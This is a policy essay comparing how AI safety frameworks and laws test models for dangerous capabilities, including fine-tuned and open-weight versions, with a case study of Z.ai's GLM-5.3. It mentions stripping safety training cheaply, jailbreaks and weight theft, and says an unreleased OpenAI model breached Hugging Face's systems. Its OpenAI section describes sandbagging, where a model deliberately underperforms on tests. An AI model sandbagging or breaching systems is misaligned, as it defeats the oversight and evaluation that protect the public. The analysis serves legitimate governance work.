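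The standard for closed models is weak in a different way because it works only while the provider controls the model. Tse and colleagues themselves note that customers can override refusals through fine-tuning services. If a company sells fine-tuning, the deployed system includes whatever customers can train the model to do through that service, so testing only the unmodified version would miss part of that system.

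The framework also accounts for how well a society can withstand misuse. The same model might be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA and too dangerous in one that doesn't. Open weights can also help defenders. Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems after safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). The framework has no formula for weighing these factors, so assessors have to use their judgement.

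The result is one of three ratings. A green rating allows full release, but only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and likely modified versions. A yellow rating calls for a staged or restricted release, and a red rating calls for suspending release. The release decision therefore depends partly on the risk from modified versions, which most of the other rules don't require.

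### The European code and the people who modify models

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, sets the same standards for open and closed models. Under its safety chapter, signatories must use elicitation methods that are at least state-of-the-art, such as fine-tuning. Evaluators must be at least as good at elicitation as the misusers in the developer's own risk scenarios, and they must test the model under the conditions in which people are expected to use it, such as with the same access to tools.

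The Code accounts for access through those scenarios. It lists a model's release and distribution strategy as a possible source of risk, along with how easily someone could remove its safeguards or steal its weights. It also requires safeguards to withstand attacks, including fine-tuning attacks, in a way that suits the release strategy. The relevant misuser might be a patient customer with a good prompt if the model is hosted, or a team with its own computers if it is open. The Code doesn't specify what resources to assume for either, so the developer, who writes the scenarios, has a lot of influence over how hard its evaluators have to try.

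Outside evaluators could limit that influence if they had enough access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code requires "appropriate" access for these evaluators without explaining what that involves. The Code mentions three standards: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to their own three levels of access, so best practice would mean black-box access with little further information.

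For an open release, though, the requirement to match misusers should outweigh current practice, because black-box access doesn't allow fine-tuning. Time is also a constraint. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas someone who downloads a model can work on it for years.

European rules also cover people who modify a model after its release. According to Tse and colleagues, a modifier becomes a "provider", with legal duties, if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

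Hardly any of the training that brings out unused skills would reach that level. If the original training run cost $60 million, a modifier paying the same prices could spend almost $20 million before passing the limit. That is about 100,000 times the $200 spent to undo Llama 2-Chat's safety training, and probably more than OpenAI's assumed adversary would spend. A company could bring out a dangerous skill, publish the result and remain well below the limit.

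The limit may still be a sensible way to decide who has to do paperwork. A low limit would put legal duties on thousands of small firms that adapt models for customer service or translation, and criminals would ignore it. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes what people can do with a model. The original developer is often the only one with a legal reason to anticipate modifications that take little computing power.

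### What the companies test

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluators test a modified version of a model even when the company plans to keep the weights private. They try to approximate everything that the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could get out of the model. They use the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version that almost never refuses, which OpenAI may have to train specially. If the company plans to release the weights, evaluators should also fine-tune the model.

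OpenAI then judges the safeguards separately. It can argue that the model's refusals withstand jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch misuse in time, or that only trusted people will have access. A hosted model can therefore have a dangerous capability and still be fit for release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the framework's highest level, and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

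Suppose a hosted model can design a dangerous virus but reliably refuses to. OpenAI's evaluators would find the skill by testing a version that doesn't refuse, and OpenAI would then have to show that its safeguards are good enough. Assessors who followed Tse and colleagues' standard for closed models could rate the same system as safe because it refuses. A company might reasonably release the model under either approach. But if it later sold fine-tuning access or someone stole the weights, a company that had followed OpenAI's approach would already have an estimate of the underlying skill, while one that had relied on the other standard might have none.

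The framework also covers sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in tests. If a model does this, evaluators should either overcome it or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's real performance. OpenAI generally treats any one round of elicitation results as a lower bound, because methods keep improving. The framework gives no figure for what an adversary could spend.

If a rival releases a model with comparable dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards in that area. It must first conclude that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. This rule applies only to safeguards, not to the capability rating, which for biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. That fixed baseline avoids part of the drift that Wallace and colleagues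 warned about, in which each developer compares its model only with the last one.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company wrote in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, repeats the warning that elicitation gives only a lower bound. Its passage on elicitation omits the instruction to fine-tune a model before publishing its weights, but the framework does require safeguards to suit the release strategy. It also requires the company to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. A plan to publish the weights would be an obvious example of such a condition.

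The company said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But by August it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models had breached Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It still used the framework's thresholds to rate Astra two weeks later.

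Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, placed a model in its third safety level if the model could do certain dangerous things immediately or after further work costing less than 1% of the total training cost. That work could include fine-tuning, better prompts and giving the model tools.

For a model that cost $100 million to train, the limit would be $1 million, roughly what OpenAI later assumed for gpt-oss. For a $5 million model, it would be $50,000. A percentage makes some sense because larger models cost more to train further, but a criminal group's budget doesn't depend on what the developer spent. If better methods halved a developer's training costs, its evaluators would have to assume only half as much effort, even if the finished model was just as dangerous.

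Later versions dropped the percentage. Under the May 2025 version, evaluators were to consider what realistic attackers could do with fine-tuning, expert prompting and supporting software. They had to test models without safety training and assume jailbreaks and weight theft were possible. Anthropic has since overhauled the policy, but the 2025 wording is still a useful contrast with the deployed-system standard because it required evaluators of a closed model to consider people who might one day hold its weights.

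The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework doesn't specify who the attacker is or what budget they have. The company aimed to test models with supporting software and other additions, so that its tests would also cover systems people were likely to build with them. This goes further than testing a plain chatbot, but the framework doesn't clearly require evaluators to retrain the model as an attacker would.

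### What the state laws leave to developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess whether their models could pose a catastrophic risk. It doesn't specify whether they should test a version without refusals or a retrained model. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet this requirement, so OpenAI largely sets the level of access that California expects its evaluators to assume. But the state can seek a fine from a large developer that fails to follow its own framework.

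New York almost adopted a more specific requirement. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have made developers describe how they test whether someone could modify a model, run it with more computing power or combine it with other software in ways that increase the risk. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the law, which takes effect in January 2027, much closer to California's.

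Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained when the governor signed it in July 2026. Audits could make a strong framework more credible, because someone outside the company would check that it had done the tests it promised. They would help less with a weak framework, because an auditor who only checks compliance would not look for tests of modified models if the company had never promised them.

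The table compares the main texts. It gives the year of each company's policy, because these change often.

| Text | What evaluators test | Whose changes they assume | Budget | What calls for a new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI and Z.ai | Open weights: a fine-tuned model. Closed: the deployed system | A well-resourced actor, for open weights | Comparable to a developer's, with no sum | Material changes in training, architecture, tools or release mode |
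| EU Code of Practice | The model with state-of-the-art elicitation | Misusers in the developer's risk scenarios | No sum | Chosen trigger points, such as wider user access, and material changes in the model or its use |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A version that hardly refuses, fine-tuned if the weights will be public | The adversary in OpenAI's threat model | No sum | New frontier models, unexpected gains, or changes such as enabling fine-tuning |
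| Anthropic, 2025 | A version without safety training | Realistic attackers, including thieves | No sum (1% of training cost in 2023) | Four times the effective computing power, or six months of better elicitation |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | The model with supporting software | Not specified | Not specified | Regular tests, and unusually large gains |
| California's SB 53 | Left to the developer | Not specified | Not specified | Left to the developer, though a substantially modified model needs a new public report |

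### How GLM-5.3 became an open model

All these tests can go out of date when access changes, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how quickly that can happen. On 14 August 2026, the company announced that it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios reported that Z.ai first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Subscribers and API users could then query the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Z.ai released the weights last. The model's skills stayed much the same throughout, but access widened from selected partners to paying customers and then to anyone.

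If Z.ai had considered only the access people had in mid-August, it could have assessed GLM-5.3 as a closed model. Two weeks later, the same weights would have needed a worst-case evaluation. Since the company had already announced the release, the sensible course was to use the delay to test modified versions. OpenAI's framework would require this, because evaluators have to fit their methods to the access they expect people to have. Tse and colleagues' framework would also require it, because a change of release mode calls for new tests. Their framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release.

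California's law would do less in a case like this. It requires a public report when a large developer releases a new model or a substantially modified one. If a company first hosted a model and later published its weights unchanged, publishing them would let other people change the model. On a plain reading, though, the law wouldn't require a second report, because the published model would be neither new nor substantially modified.

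Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* gives scores for the model as released, but no results from tests of altered versions or from the two-week safety evaluation. The delay gave security partners a useful chance to find and fix flaws before attackers had the weights. But it can't show what a well-resourced actor could train the model to do unless someone tried such training during those two weeks.

The model's history gives some idea of what such an actor might achieve. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and according to the model card, all of its gains came from further training.

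| Test of hacking skill | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (developing exploits) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit (869 tasks) | 29 solved | 105 solved |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit (869 tasks) | 39 solved | 130 solved |

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that anyone could already download and modify GLM-5.2 in June. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that the model probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at the time. About two months later, Z.ai had more than doubled its ExploitBench score without training a new base model.

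The framework that Z.ai helped to write defines a well-resourced actor as one with resources comparable to a developer's team, and Z.ai's team had just shown what such resources could do with this base model. By that standard, a full assessment of GLM-5.2 in June should have predicted something close to the August results. But according to the model card, hacking skill grew faster than even Z.ai had anticipated, so an evaluator with a smaller budget could easily set the worst case too low.

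Z.ai hasn't published the data it used for the extra training or what the training cost, so another team might have needed far more time and money. We also can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from skills the model already had but rarely used, and how much came from new ones. Z.ai had the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, which could draw out existing skills or teach new ones.

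The same jump makes tests of other open models less reassuring. In July, the US and British institutes found that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the best closed models, with their safeguards off, managed it on 20 tasks on average. But in Z.ai's tests, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on the benchmark overall, and GLM-5.2 scored lower than that before further training raised its score to 54.4%. The July result describes Kimi K3 as the institutes tested it, and is much weaker evidence of what the model could do by the autumn if another company trained it further.

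### Theft, new services and better methods

A company can prepare for publishing a model's weights, but theft gives no warning, so a rule that requires a new test when access changes would trigger that test too late. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy accounted for possible theft in its capability tests. OpenAI relies mostly on security controls that become stricter as a model becomes more dangerous. Its tests of model versions that don't refuse requests would also indicate some of what a thief could do, but they would leave out the effect of fine-tuning. OpenAI requires tests with fine-tuning only when it expects to release the weights.

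The European code treats a model's vulnerability to theft as a source of risk and requires security measures. It exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights are already public, on the reasonable view that a thief would gain little from them. California requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. However, its law counts theft of the weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury, and does not require developers to estimate beforehand what a thief could train the model to do.

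A new fine-tuning service is easier to foresee but also easier to overlook, because the company's standard model stays the same. OpenAI names it as a change that can require new tests. The European code allows developers to set trigger points based on user access, and Tse and colleagues' phrase "release mode" could reasonably cover it. California's rule about substantially modified models probably wouldn't cover it, since the company's customers will modify the model later, rather than the company itself.

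Better elicitation can change a test result even when the weights and the access stay the same. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a new assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other methods had built up. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, but it later wrote only of testing regularly. OpenAI monitors new methods and reassesses its evaluations as needed. A fixed interval is cruder than reassessing as needed, but outsiders can check whether a company has kept to it. Neither approach would have been certain to catch GLM-5.2's improvement, which took about two months.

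Tse and colleagues list changes that should prompt a developer to test again, but all of them concern the developer's own model or release, so a better method from an unrelated laboratory wouldn't clearly qualify. They also ask developers to review whether trends in capability call for different thresholds, though for open models that review can influence only the next release. If assessors later decide that a published model belongs in the red category, the framework leaves the response to hosting sites, companies that use the model and other defenders. Hugging Face lists about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month, plus 3 fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones, and Z.ai can't recall any of them.
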